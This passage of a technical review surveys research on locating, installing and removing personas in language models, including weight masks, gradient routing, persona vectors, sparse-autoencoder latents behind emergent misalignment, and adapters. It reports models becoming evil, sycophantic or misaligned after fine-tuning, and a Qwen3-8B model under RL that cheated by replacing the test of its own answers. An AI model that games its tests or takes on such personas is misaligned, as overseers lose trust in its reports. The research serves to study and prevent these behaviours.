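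$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\;\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j^{+} - \mu_j^{-}}{\sqrt{v_j^{+} + v_j^{-}} + \varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $\mu_j^{+}$ and $\mu_j^{-}$ are the averages of input $j$ for the two personas, $v_j^{+}$ and $v_j^{-}$ are the variances, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and $\phi$ can be a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If every variance in the example is 0.5, the fraction is about $(0, 1, -1)$ for the introvert. The introvert mask then keeps the weights in the second column, $-0.5$ and 0.8, and the extravert mask keeps those in the third, 0.4 and $-0.6$. The two masks now share no weights, and neither includes the weight of 2.0, which had the highest score for both personas.

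### How well the masks work

Ye and colleagues tested the masks on three behaviours from a set of questions, each with an answer that shows the behaviour and an opposing answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-2-13B, using the better of the two versions of each kind of mask.

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 41.0 | 44.0 | 58.5 |
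| Prompt with retrieved examples | 45.5 | 50.5 | 64.5 |
| Ordinary mask | 52.0 | 58.5 | 89.0 |
| Contrastive mask | 56.5 | 66.0 | 96.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0 | 71.0 | 97.5 |

The masks outperformed prompting on all three behaviours, and fine-tuning outperformed the masks. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern, with power-seeking accuracy of 45.5% with a prompt, 60.5% with the best mask and 69.5% after fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best mask scored 58.0% and the prompt 44.5%.

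The power-seeking result is weak. If each question has two possible answers, guessing would score 50%. All the accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions and a standard error of about 3.5 points. The best mask for Llama-2-13B would then be less than two standard errors better than guessing. The prompt was also unlikely to work, because these results come from the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions. Ye and colleagues also tested their masks on the instruction-tuned version, where wealth-seeking accuracy rose to as much as 70.5%, but they give no prompt result for that version. The hallucination result is much stronger, but that test measures how well the model identifies hallucinations, which is the least like a persona.

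In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues used the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types by four letters: introverted or extraverted (I/E), intuitive or sensing (N/S), feeling or thinking (F/T), and judging or perceiving (J/P). They acknowledge that it is not a validated psychological test. With 60% of the weights deleted, the Sparse masks produced the intended type in 75% of cases, which would be 12 of the 16 types, and the Wanda masks did so in 43.75%, or 7 of 16. The Wanda figure rose to 68.75% when only 40% of the weights were deleted.

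Some masks failed by producing a neighbouring type. The INFJ mask, for example, tended to produce an INFP. At layer 25 of Llama-2-13B, activations under the INFJ and INFP masks had a cosine of 0.97, but only 0.44 with those of the unmasked model. So both masks changed the model a great deal, and in nearly the same way. Most of that shared change probably comes from deleting so many weights, and only a little from the persona.

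Ye and colleagues also report that pruning hardly affects general ability. On Llama-3-8B, MMLU accuracy fell from 37.8% to 36.9% with the Wanda mask and to 36.2% with the Sparse mask. The starting score was not far above guessing, though, so it had little room to fall. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the Sparse mask lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 65.3%.

### How far opposed masks differ

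A mask of this kind counts as a very large edit in the formal problem. Llama-2-13B has about 12.7 billion weights in the matrices that Ye and colleagues prune, so a sparsity of 0.6 sets about 7.6 billion of them to zero and keeps 5.1 billion. A successful mask shows that a persona survives heavy pruning, or that pruning can bring it out, but not that a small set of weights installs it.

The difference between the masks for opposed traits better indicates how many weights are specific to a persona. Ye and colleagues report average differences of 1.34% for I/E, 1.08% for F/T, 0.76% for J/P and 0.75% for N/S, with slightly larger differences in feed-forward layers than in attention layers. If these are shares of all the positions in a mask, then opposed masks differ at 95 to 170 million weights and share 98% to 99% of the weights they keep. The traits with the smallest differences were also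 the hardest to switch.

Even these differences may not be due to personality, because any two samples of text give slightly different averages, and so slightly different masks. The paper doesn't compare two masks made from different samples for the same persona, which would show how much of the 1% is noise. It also doesn't test a random mask or a mask made from neutral text, though deleting 60% of a model's weights could change its questionnaire answers whatever text guided the pruning.

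A second measure of overlap is hard to reconcile with the first. For the power-seeking and wealth-seeking masks, Ye and colleagues divide the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one, which gives 0.40 for Wanda and 0.24 for Sparse. By this measure, the opposed Myers–Briggs masks would score about 0.97, and two random masks that each keep 40% of the weights would score 0.25. If both experiments used the same sparsity, the two similar personas shared far fewer weights than the opposite ones did, and the Sparse masks overlapped no more than chance, which the paper does not explain.

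The separation between contrastive masks is not evidence that the model stores the two personas in different weights, because the method imposes it. After choosing the weights for the "seek" persona, the method excludes them from the mask for the "reject" persona, so even two personas with identical activations would receive masks that share no weights. The order also matters, because the second mask can include only weights left out of the first. Contrastive masks may still control behaviour better.

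In a more useful test, Ye and colleagues masked Llama-3-8B to produce an INFP, then restored one matrix at a time. With the full mask, the model scored 15 for perceiving and 4 for judging. Restoring one feed-forward matrix in layer 3 changed the scores to 6 and 13, while restoring an attention matrix in layer 0 left them at 17 and 2. The model has 224 such matrices, so the deletions in a single one account for much of the shift on this trait. Masking that matrix alone might be enough to install the trait, which would be a far smaller edit, but the paper reports only restorations. One could also start from the full model and delete only the weights that the introvert mask keeps and the extravert mask drops, which would directly test a removal set of about 85 million weights.

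### Splitting weights into simpler parts

Superposition may make single weights as hard to interpret as single neurons. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore learn the units from the model. Their method, a form of parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

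Each part responds to one direction in the input, $v_c$, and writes one direction to the output, $u_c$. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can separate features that share neurons.

The parts should add up to the original weights, and the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input. A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each part at each token, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each part by a number between $g_c$ and 1, so a part with an importance of 1 stays unchanged, while a part with an importance of 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. The output should stay nearly the same whichever numbers the method picks. Since testing every combination would take too long, training tries random combinations and also searches for those that change the output most.

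This is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant parts at once. If two parts cancel each other, as in the exclusive-or network described by Hadad and colleagues, Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important, because removing only one changes the output. The method can therefore return a set larger than the minimum, but its sets should come close to meeting Hadad and colleagues' monotonicity condition.

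Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a model with four layers and 67 million weights. Some of the parts they found in attention layers spanned several heads. If personas in larger models also span several heads, counting heads would overstate the number of separate mechanisms. As a demonstration, they edited the model by hand to change how it predicts emoticons. This behavior is much narrower than a persona, and a model this small could hardly maintain a persona through a conversation.

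In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) edit larger models with a method called PISCES. They take the fixed vector $v_i$ that each feed-forward neuron adds to the residual stream and use a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained dictionary of features, to express it as a list of feature strengths $m_f^i$. The edit then has four steps.

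1. Find the features that raise or lower the probability of words related to the concept, and check them by hand.
2. For each such feature $f$, find its largest strength in any neuron, $\hat m_f$.
3. Select the neurons where $m_f^i \ge \tau\, \hat m_f$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1.
4. In those neurons, set the strength to $-\mu\, \hat m_f$, where $\mu$ controls the force of the edit, and convert the result back into a weight vector.

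This keeps most of what a neuron does and changes only the part related to the concept. In the earlier example with two neurons and three features, it could remove $f_2$ without switching off either neuron.

After the edit, Gemma-2-2B-IT kept 14.3% of its original accuracy on questions about the erased concept, 84.1% on related subjects and 97.2% on MMLU. With RMU, one of the unlearning methods that Li and colleagues tested, it kept 21.8%, 77.2% and 92.3%. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) repeated the comparison on eight concepts with open-ended questions and found the two methods about equally good at erasing. Accuracy on the concept was 6.5% for PISCES and 8.2% for RMU on Gemma, and 5.3% and 4.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

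The concepts included Harry Potter, guns, golf and uranium. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say they aim to remove knowledge rather than attributes or biases, so they were not targeting personas. The first step would also be a problem for a persona such as a flatterer, who can use ordinary words rather than a distinctive vocabulary like Harry Potter's. Features that promote words like "flattery" are probably for talking about flattery, so deleting them might leave a model that still flatters but can no longer describe a flatterer. Li and colleagues ask for the opposite from a successful removal. One could instead select features by their effect on a trait score and keep the rest of the method.

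### Gradient routing

All the methods so far look for a trait after ordinary training has put it wherever it happened to go. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, decide the location in advance. In ordinary training, each example sends a gradient back through the network, and the gradient determines how the weights change. Gradient routing multiplies it along the way by factors that depend on the example $z$:

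$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}(z)\, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v} .$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is a value inside the network, and the sum covers the values $u$ that depend directly on $v$. If all the factors $\alpha$ are 1, this is ordinary training. A factor of 0 blocks the gradient, so the example doesn't update earlier weights through that point. The factors don't change the forward pass. After training, the researchers delete the region they sent the unwanted material to.

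In the simplest experiment, they trained a model with 303 million weights and confined everything it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. That number also became linked to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, though they had confined only "California" to it. Adding a value to the number then made the model write about California. The installation set has only one member here, which is enough because training had tied the topic to that number.

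In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed training on 20 virology-related words to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these 640 neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons evidently held much more than virology. After a short repair on ordinary text and brief retraining on two virology examples, the loss was 0.18 above the original on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

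Gradient routing has an advantage over filtering unwanted text out of the training data when only some of that text is labelled. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of forests and trees from a small model trained on children's stories. When they labelled only some of the relevant stories, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering out the labelled stories did. They attribute this to absorption. Once labelled examples have built useful features in the chosen region, the model also uses those features on unlabelled examples, which makes it less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. Routing also worsened performance on the other stories, in proportion to how much text they routed.

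### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) modifies gradient routing to make removal cleaner. Cloud and colleagues' earlier version blocks gradients at activations, which also disturbs the gradients of other weights and still lets some unwanted material through. The new method, selective gradient masking, computes all gradients as usual and then discards those for weights that should not change.

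| Training text | Weights in use | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | All | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as other text | All except the reserved weights | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row teaches the model to manage without the reserved weights, so setting them to zero after training does less damage.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, confining Spanish to 64 feed-forward neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer. To measure how much Spanish the other weights learned, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled and removed the reserved weights after training. The model then performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled number. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64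 million weights.

They also confined biology in a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, reserving 1.6% of the neurons in each layer for it. After removal, the model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained without the biology articles, probably because those models still learned some biology from other articles. On other subjects, it was slightly worse than a model with ordinary training, as if it had been trained with 5% or 6% less compute. Retraining on biology text restored the original performance after 350 steps, the same number as for a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed only 50 steps, which suggests that RMU had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

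These weights are a removal set for the full model. Putting them back restores the capability, so they are also an installation set for the reduced model. In models with ordinary training, the two sets can differ a lot in size, as they did for the backdoor in SafeSeek. The researchers chose the size of the reserved region, so it is only an upper limit on the minimum. Shrinking the region until removal no longer works would give a tighter limit, but it wouldn't show how many weights the same capability occupies in a model with ordinary training.

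### From knowledge to behaviour

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) confined a habit of cheating on a task, which is closer to a persona trait than knowledge of Spanish or biology is. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, but the model could also earn the reward by tampering with the test of its own answer. They froze the original weights and trained only two sets of extra neurons in every layer. When an automatic monitor caught the model cheating, they updated only the second set on that attempt. Otherwise they updated both sets.

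With both sets in place, the model replaced the test with a trivial one in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the second set reduced all forms of cheating to nearly zero, including forms that the monitor could not detect. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model still solved about 16 percentage points more than before the training. Ward and colleagues also ran a control with the same extra neurons and the same deletion but no routing. That model still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so the routing made the difference.

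This approach could probably work for a persona too, since a judge model could flag malicious or sycophantic replies in the same way. Absorption would help because no judge would catch every reply that shows the persona.

A persona learned before routing starts is harder to confine. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move a trained model's hazardous knowledge into removable parts. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, a test of such knowledge, after those parts were removed. Gradient masking keeps new material out of the original weights but doesn't remove what they already contain. If Beckmann and Butlin are right that fine-tuning only activates malicious dispositions from earlier training, routing during fine-tuning would confine the activation and leave the dispositions in place. A removal set found this way might be small, but a prompt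 or further fine-tuning could bring the persona back. Confining the persona itself would require routing from the start of training, which Shilov and colleagues have tried only on models much smaller than those used in persona research.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Training can also make every mechanism smaller without choosing which weights hold each one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually raising the share of zeros. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Ye and colleagues also delete all but the highest-scoring weights, but only once, after training, so the model has no chance to adapt.

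Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. They used learned masks to find the smallest circuit that did each task well enough. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing quotes had 12 units joined by nine weights. Keeping only a task's circuit preserved performance on that task, and deleting the circuit from the full model severely reduced performance.

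Even here, the search did not return minimal sets, because it often kept units with almost no effect that the researchers had to remove by hand. But they understood one circuit well enough to predict a failure. The model averages a signal over the preceding text to determine whether to close a nested list, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause an error. This error occurred in both that model and ordinary models of similar ability.

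*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually. This was not true of ordinary models, so an exact list of persona weights in Llama-2-13B might explain very little about how the persona works.

The main obstacle is that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce competitive models. None of their 20 tasks involves a persona. They suggest training a sparse model to imitate an existing one on a narrow range of text, such as text involving deception or refusal. In early tests of this idea, they changed a feature in a sparse model and translated the change into the activations of an ordinary model, which shifted the ordinary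 model's choice of quote mark. A persona would be harder to study this way because no narrow range of text would cover it.

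## Directions and low-rank weight changes

The size of an edit has so far been measured by counting parts of a network, such as heads, neurons or weights, but it can also be measured by counting directions. In the earlier example of three features shared between two neurons, removing $f_2$ required changing two neurons but only one direction. Persona edits can be very small by this measure, and several groups have installed or suppressed a malicious persona with a single vector. But a direction isn't tied to any particular component, so editing one can involve any number of heads and neurons.

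### Small in rank, dense in weights

The rank of a weight change is the number of independent directions it writes. A rank-one change to a matrix $W$ is the product of two vectors, $b$ and $a$:

$$W' = W + b\,a^\top, \qquad W'h = Wh + (a^\top h)\,b .$$

The edited matrix produces its original output plus the vector $b$, scaled by an amount that depends on the input $h$. In a feed-forward layer, for example, the down-projection matrix holds the output vectors of all the neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, this matrix has 3,584 rows and 18,944 columns, or 67.9 million weights. The vectors $a$ and $b$ together hold 3,584 + 18,944 = 22,528 numbers, about as many as the weights of two neurons. The edit changes the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ by $b_i a_j$, so it alters every weight in the matrix unless some of those numbers are zero. The size of the edit is therefore 1 if we count directions, 18,944 if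 we count neurons and 67.9 million if we count weights.

A steering vector is a special case of a rank-one weight change, in which $a^\top h$ is the same for every token and the change therefore adds the same multiple of $b$ at each one.

Removing a direction permanently takes a much denser edit. To stop a model from writing along a direction $v$ of length 1, one replaces each matrix that writes to the residual stream with

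$$W' = (I - v\,v^\top)\,W .$$

Each of these changes has rank one, and $v$ has only 3,584 entries. But in Qwen2.5-7B the changes apply to 56 attention and feed-forward output matrices, which hold about 2.26 billion weights, or 30% of the model. The token embeddings must be changed in the same way.

Counting directions also changes what "minimal" means. Heads form a finite list, so we can test leaving out each one. But a plane has infinitely many pairs of axes, and dropping one axis may break the edit for some pairs and not for others. A set of directions is therefore minimal in a useful sense only if no smaller subspace of its span also works. The earlier caution about trained edits also applies to vectors optimised by a search, and a vector taken from the model's own activations is better evidence of something already in the model.

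### Persona vectors

Anthropic computes each persona vector from the model's own activations, using the difference between averages described earlier. An automated procedure writes the contrasting prompts from the trait's name and description. Anthropic mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but also tested politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. Adding the evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts. One direction is therefore enough to bring out each of these traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

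Fine-tuning can install several traits at once, though. A model that Anthropic fine-tuned on wrong answers to maths problems became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Subtracting the vector for one of these traits may therefore remove only part of what the training installed.

Subtracting the unwanted vector after training also reduces capability, as described earlier. Anthropic avoided most of that loss by adding the vector during fine-tuning and leaving it out afterwards. The added vector already supplies the unwanted trait that helps fit the data, so fine-tuning changes the weights less in that direction. This limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

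The sign of the steering matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) did the reverse and steered Qwen2.5-7B away from a misalignment direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Broadly misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. With random directions of the same size, the rate was between 15.5% and 19.4%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the rise to the optimiser overcompensating for the push. An edit that suppresses a persona at inference can therefore strengthen it when applied during training.

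### The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o

To compute a persona vector, the researcher has to name the trait first. A sparse autoencoder removes that requirement because it supplies a long list of candidate directions in advance. It approximates an activation $x$ as

$$x \approx c + \sum_k z_k\, d_k ,$$

where $c$ is a constant vector, $d_k$ is the fixed direction of latent $k$ and $z_k$ is how active the latent is. For any given token, nearly all the $z_k$ are zero.

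Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They searched these latents for the cause of emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, and narrowed the list in four steps.

1. They gave 44 prompts to the original model and to the fine-tuned ones, and measured how much the average activation of each latent rose.
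2. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases.
3. They added each latent's direction to the original model, and kept those that produced the most misalignment within their 10% cap on incoherent answers.
4. They subtracted the remaining directions in the misaligned models to see whether the misalignment went away.

Ten latents remained, and the "toxic persona" latent had the strongest effect. It is called latent 10 because it ranked tenth by increase in activation. Some of the other nine ranked far lower, including one at 573, so the latents whose activation increases most do not necessarily have the strongest effect. On ordinary text, latent 10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona.

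Steering with a single autoencoder latent is stronger evidence of an existing persona than a trained edit would be. The autoencoder learned its directions from pretraining text, without any data from the misaligned models. Picking one latent out of 2.1 million takes about 21 bits, and setting the strength takes a few more, which is very little information for specifying a new character.

But latent 10 installs a slightly different persona from the one that fine-tuning installed. When steered with it, GPT-4o recommended more illegal acts but didn't make more factual mistakes, whereas a latent for sarcasm and satire did cause factual mistakes. Each fine-tuned model showed its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no single latent reproduced any of those mixtures. One latent therefore counts as an installation set if the trait score covers only malice, but a score that compared the whole profile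 of behaviours would probably require several latents.

### The replication in four open models

In their replication, Vetter and colleagues used public autoencoders for four open models. They compared each model fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers with the same model fine-tuned on good answers from the same field, which cancels changes caused by the subject alone. They picked about 30 latents per model from the 200 that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field, by reading descriptions of what activates them. The table shows the results of adding single latents to aligned models. The last column is the highest rate among the fine-tuned models that also kept incoherent answers at or below 10%.

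| Model | Latents tried | Latents that induced misalignment | Best single latent | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 21.3% |

The headline figure of 62% comes from one latent in the largest model. This latent responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. Each rate is based on 240 answers to eight questions, so the difference between 24.6% and 22.9% for Llama is four answers. A single latent clearly had a larger effect than fine-tuning only in the two Gemma models.

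As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered each model with 50 random latents drawn from the same pool of latents that had shifted most. The highest rates these latents reached averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. These figures cover three of the models but not Gemma 3 27B, so the most striking result has no random baseline. The averages for the chosen latents are low because four out of five had no effect. As in GPT-4o, the size of a latent's shift did not predict its effect.

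Subtracting one latent from the misaligned versions of Gemma 2 reduced the misalignment rate to about 1% for all three fields. Adding latents that fine-tuning had suppressed worked about as well. A latent for the assistant's description of its own role reduced the rate from 22.9% to 1.7% in the Llama model trained on medical answers, and one for safety warnings reduced it from 20.7% to 2.5% in Qwen. Models trained on security answers were harder to repair.

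The latents that installed misalignment best often did not remove it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the strongest inducing latent failed to repair the fine-tuned models across fields. Installation and removal sets can therefore differ even when each has a single latent, as they did earlier for neurons in a backdoor.

### Why one latent can suffice while hundreds differ

Counts of the latents that differ between personas are much larger. Murugan's *Persona Subgraphs* compared eight personas in Gemma-2-2B and found 620 to 1,369 "signature" features for each, concentrated in layers 21 to 24, near the end of the network. On the overlap measure that Ye and colleagues used for their weight masks, pairs of personas averaged 21.3%, which means that two sets of equal size share about 35% of their features. Amplifying a persona's features changed the output as expected. In the four models that Vetter and colleagues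 studied, fine-tuning shifted 7% to 27% of all latents. Even 7% is about 9,000 latents in a dictionary of 131,000.

A single latent could still control the persona, because these numbers include the persona's consequences as well as its causes. A vector added after layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B enters the input of every component in the remaining 14 layers, which contain 392 heads and about 265,000 neurons. Many of their outputs will change slightly, and so will the latents that describe those outputs.

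A second reason is that steering can push one latent much further than fine-tuning does. Suppose fine-tuning raises 20 latents from 0 to 1, and the persona appears when their sum reaches 10. Resetting one latent to 0 leaves a sum of 19, so no single latent is necessary, and the smallest removal set has 11 latents. But in the original model, raising one latent by 10 installs the persona. Subtracting 11 from one latent in the fine-tuned model also suppresses it, even though that latent contributed only 1 to the sum.

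Successful subtraction is therefore weak evidence that the latent was responsible. Projection is a fairer test because it removes only the activation's existing component along the direction and can't push it past zero. Drake and Eberstadt tried this on Qwen2.5-32B after fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Projecting out the model's own misalignment direction in the most effective group of layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while projecting out a random direction left them at about 22%. Projecting out the misalignment direction in every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made more of the answers incoherent.

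Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a similar difference between installing and removing a persona with a subspace of four directions. The subspace came from having Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same replies after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious, so the difference in activations could come only from the description. Adding larger amounts of this subspace to the model, without fine-tuning it on harmful data, raised misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%, with at least 98% of responses still coherent. A random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers. But projecting the subspace out of a model that fine-tuning had misaligned, while it wrote, removed only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%).

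### Blocking latents during fine-tuning

Prevention is a third task, distinct from both installation and removal. Here the researcher fine-tunes on harmful data and tries to stop the persona from forming. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected 20 latents at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by testing, as Wang and colleagues had done, whether each could both induce and repair misalignment. During fine-tuning they added a penalty,

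$$L_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{0})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^{0} - z_k)^2\Big],$$

where $z_k^{0}$ is the latent's activation in a frozen copy of the original model. $K^+$ contains the latents that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ those that fall. The penalty is zero unless a latent moves in the harmful direction, so the model remains free to change in other ways.

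Without the penalty, fine-tuning on bad financial advice made 40% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced that to 21% with almost no side effects, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing all layers after the twentieth worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% while keeping coherence close to normal.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that the same 20 latents also worked for six other datasets, covering health, law, careers, education, cars and vulnerable code. At one setting of the penalty, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models followed the narrow task they were trained on 4% less often. Preserving the narrow task is a demanding test because the task itself was to give bad advice.

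Neither penalising random latents nor choosing latents only by how much they had changed gave the same protection. Blocking more than 20 latents reduced misalignment further, so 20 is a chosen cutoff, not a natural size for the set.

The protection did not last either. When training continued for several more epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the layers after layer 20 were frozen, so it did not depend on those layers learning to work around the block. Replacing the layer 20 activation with the original model's activation at each token during generation removed the misalignment again. The relevant signal therefore still passed through layer 20, but along directions that the 20 blocked latents did not cover. A new search, run on the model after misalignment had returned, found other latents at layer 20 that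 could control the misalignment, and blocking both groups of latents kept the misalignment rate lower.

This outcome makes sense geometrically, because 20 latents can span at most 20 of the 4,096 dimensions in this model's residual stream, and gradient descent can use the rest. Nadaf's subspace held up better under a harsher method. Projecting it out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and they did not return in a second epoch. Projecting out a random subspace of the same rank left them at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, with adherence falling from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf acknowledges that the projection may have removed the ability to play any bad character, in which case it prevented the persona by preventing the training from working at all.

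### Rank-one adapters

A LoRA adapter restricts fine-tuning to a few directions from the start. It leaves a matrix $W$ frozen and trains an addition $BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. The shared inner dimension is the rank, and at rank one the addition is the product $b\,a^\top$ from above.

Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Turner and colleagues (2025) that produced emergent misalignment with only a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. Turner and colleagues also reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In models with 14 billion parameters, they reached 40% misalignment while 99% of answers stayed coherent, although Wang and colleagues give that rate for models of this size in general, not for the rank-one adapter. A rank-one adapter has thousands of trained numbers, so it is weaker evidence about the original model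 than a single latent is. Its success still limits how complicated the change has to be, because adding one vector to the output of one matrix, at a strength that varies with the input, can be enough for narrow training to produce a broad persona.

Drake and Eberstadt found that higher-rank adapters can produce less of the persona than lower-rank ones. They trained adapters of different ranks for Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code, in which the answers contain security flaws but no openly harmful statements.

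| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

Training all the weights on the same code produced almost no misalignment (about 0.3%). Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter can't build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it strengthens an existing persona that makes such code a little more likely. With more capacity, the model can learn the narrow skill directly. The changes in activation fit this account. They pointed slightly towards the misalignment direction at rank one (a cosine of 0.17), less so at rank 64 (0.05) and slightly away from it after full fine-tuning ($-0.10$).

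These adapters, however, covered every linear matrix in the model, so "rank one" here means a rank-one change to hundreds of matrices, not the single edit that Turner and colleagues made. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, the same code produced at most about 2% misalignment at any rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned, so high capacity does not prevent misalignment when the data is openly harmful. The number of directions needed to install a persona therefore depends on both the training data and the model.

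Because adapters are additions to the weights, one can also scale them and add them together:

$$W' = W + s_1 B_1 A_1 + s_2 B_2 A_2 .$$

Researchers have trained rank-64 adapters to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each adapter shifted its own trait more than the other four. Multiplying an adapter by a negative number reversed its shift, and combining two adapters produced roughly the shifts that each produced separately. Rank-one adapters still controlled the traits strongly. But the training procedure also had effects of its own. A control adapter, trained not to change any of the five traits, altered how often the model apologised without cause almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did.

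Addition worked less well for misalignment. Nadaf trained four adapters for Qwen2.5-14B on bad data from four domains and added them up without further training. The sum raised the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but three of the four adapters each raised it more on their own. If each adapter had contributed a share of the same persona direction, the sum should have had a stronger effect than any single adapter.

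### Whether different fine-tunes share a direction

If every route to misalignment used the same direction, a single vector could be used to control the persona in every case. Nadaf credits Soligo and colleagues (2025) with finding that separately fine-tuned models converge on nearly the same direction, and tested this on three adapters released by Turner and colleagues, which were trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After Nadaf removed the part of the shift common to all three, the similarity index was still 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters under the same calculation.

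Drake and Eberstadt came to a different conclusion with the 32B model. They compared the directions for insecure code and for the same three kinds of advice after whitening, which rescales the space so that directions in which activations always vary a lot don't dominate the cosine. Code and medical advice had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from repeated training runs on the same code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise can't explain the low values. The cosine between financial and sports advice was 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after.

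The two results are hard to compare because Nadaf measured how far fine-tuning moved the activations, while Drake and Eberstadt measured the difference between a model's misaligned and aligned answers. The models also differed in size, and three of Drake and Eberstadt's four directions came from full fine-tuning instead of adapters. Both analyses corrected for generic similarity, but in different ways, and the choice evidently matters a great deal.

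Interventions also give mixed evidence for a shared mechanism. Latents found with financial advice protected models trained on six other datasets, which suggests the mechanism is shared. But projecting the direction for insecure code out of the model trained on medical advice did not remove its misalignment, while projecting out that model's own direction did. Drake and Eberstadt added the direction for insecure code from one model to another that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.8% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The direction transfers between models, but it installs misalignment far less effectively than the best latents in the Gemma models.

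A partly shared subspace would fit most of these findings. If so, a removal set for one fine-tuned model may need more directions to work on another, and a set that works on all of them could need many directions.

### Which components read and write a direction

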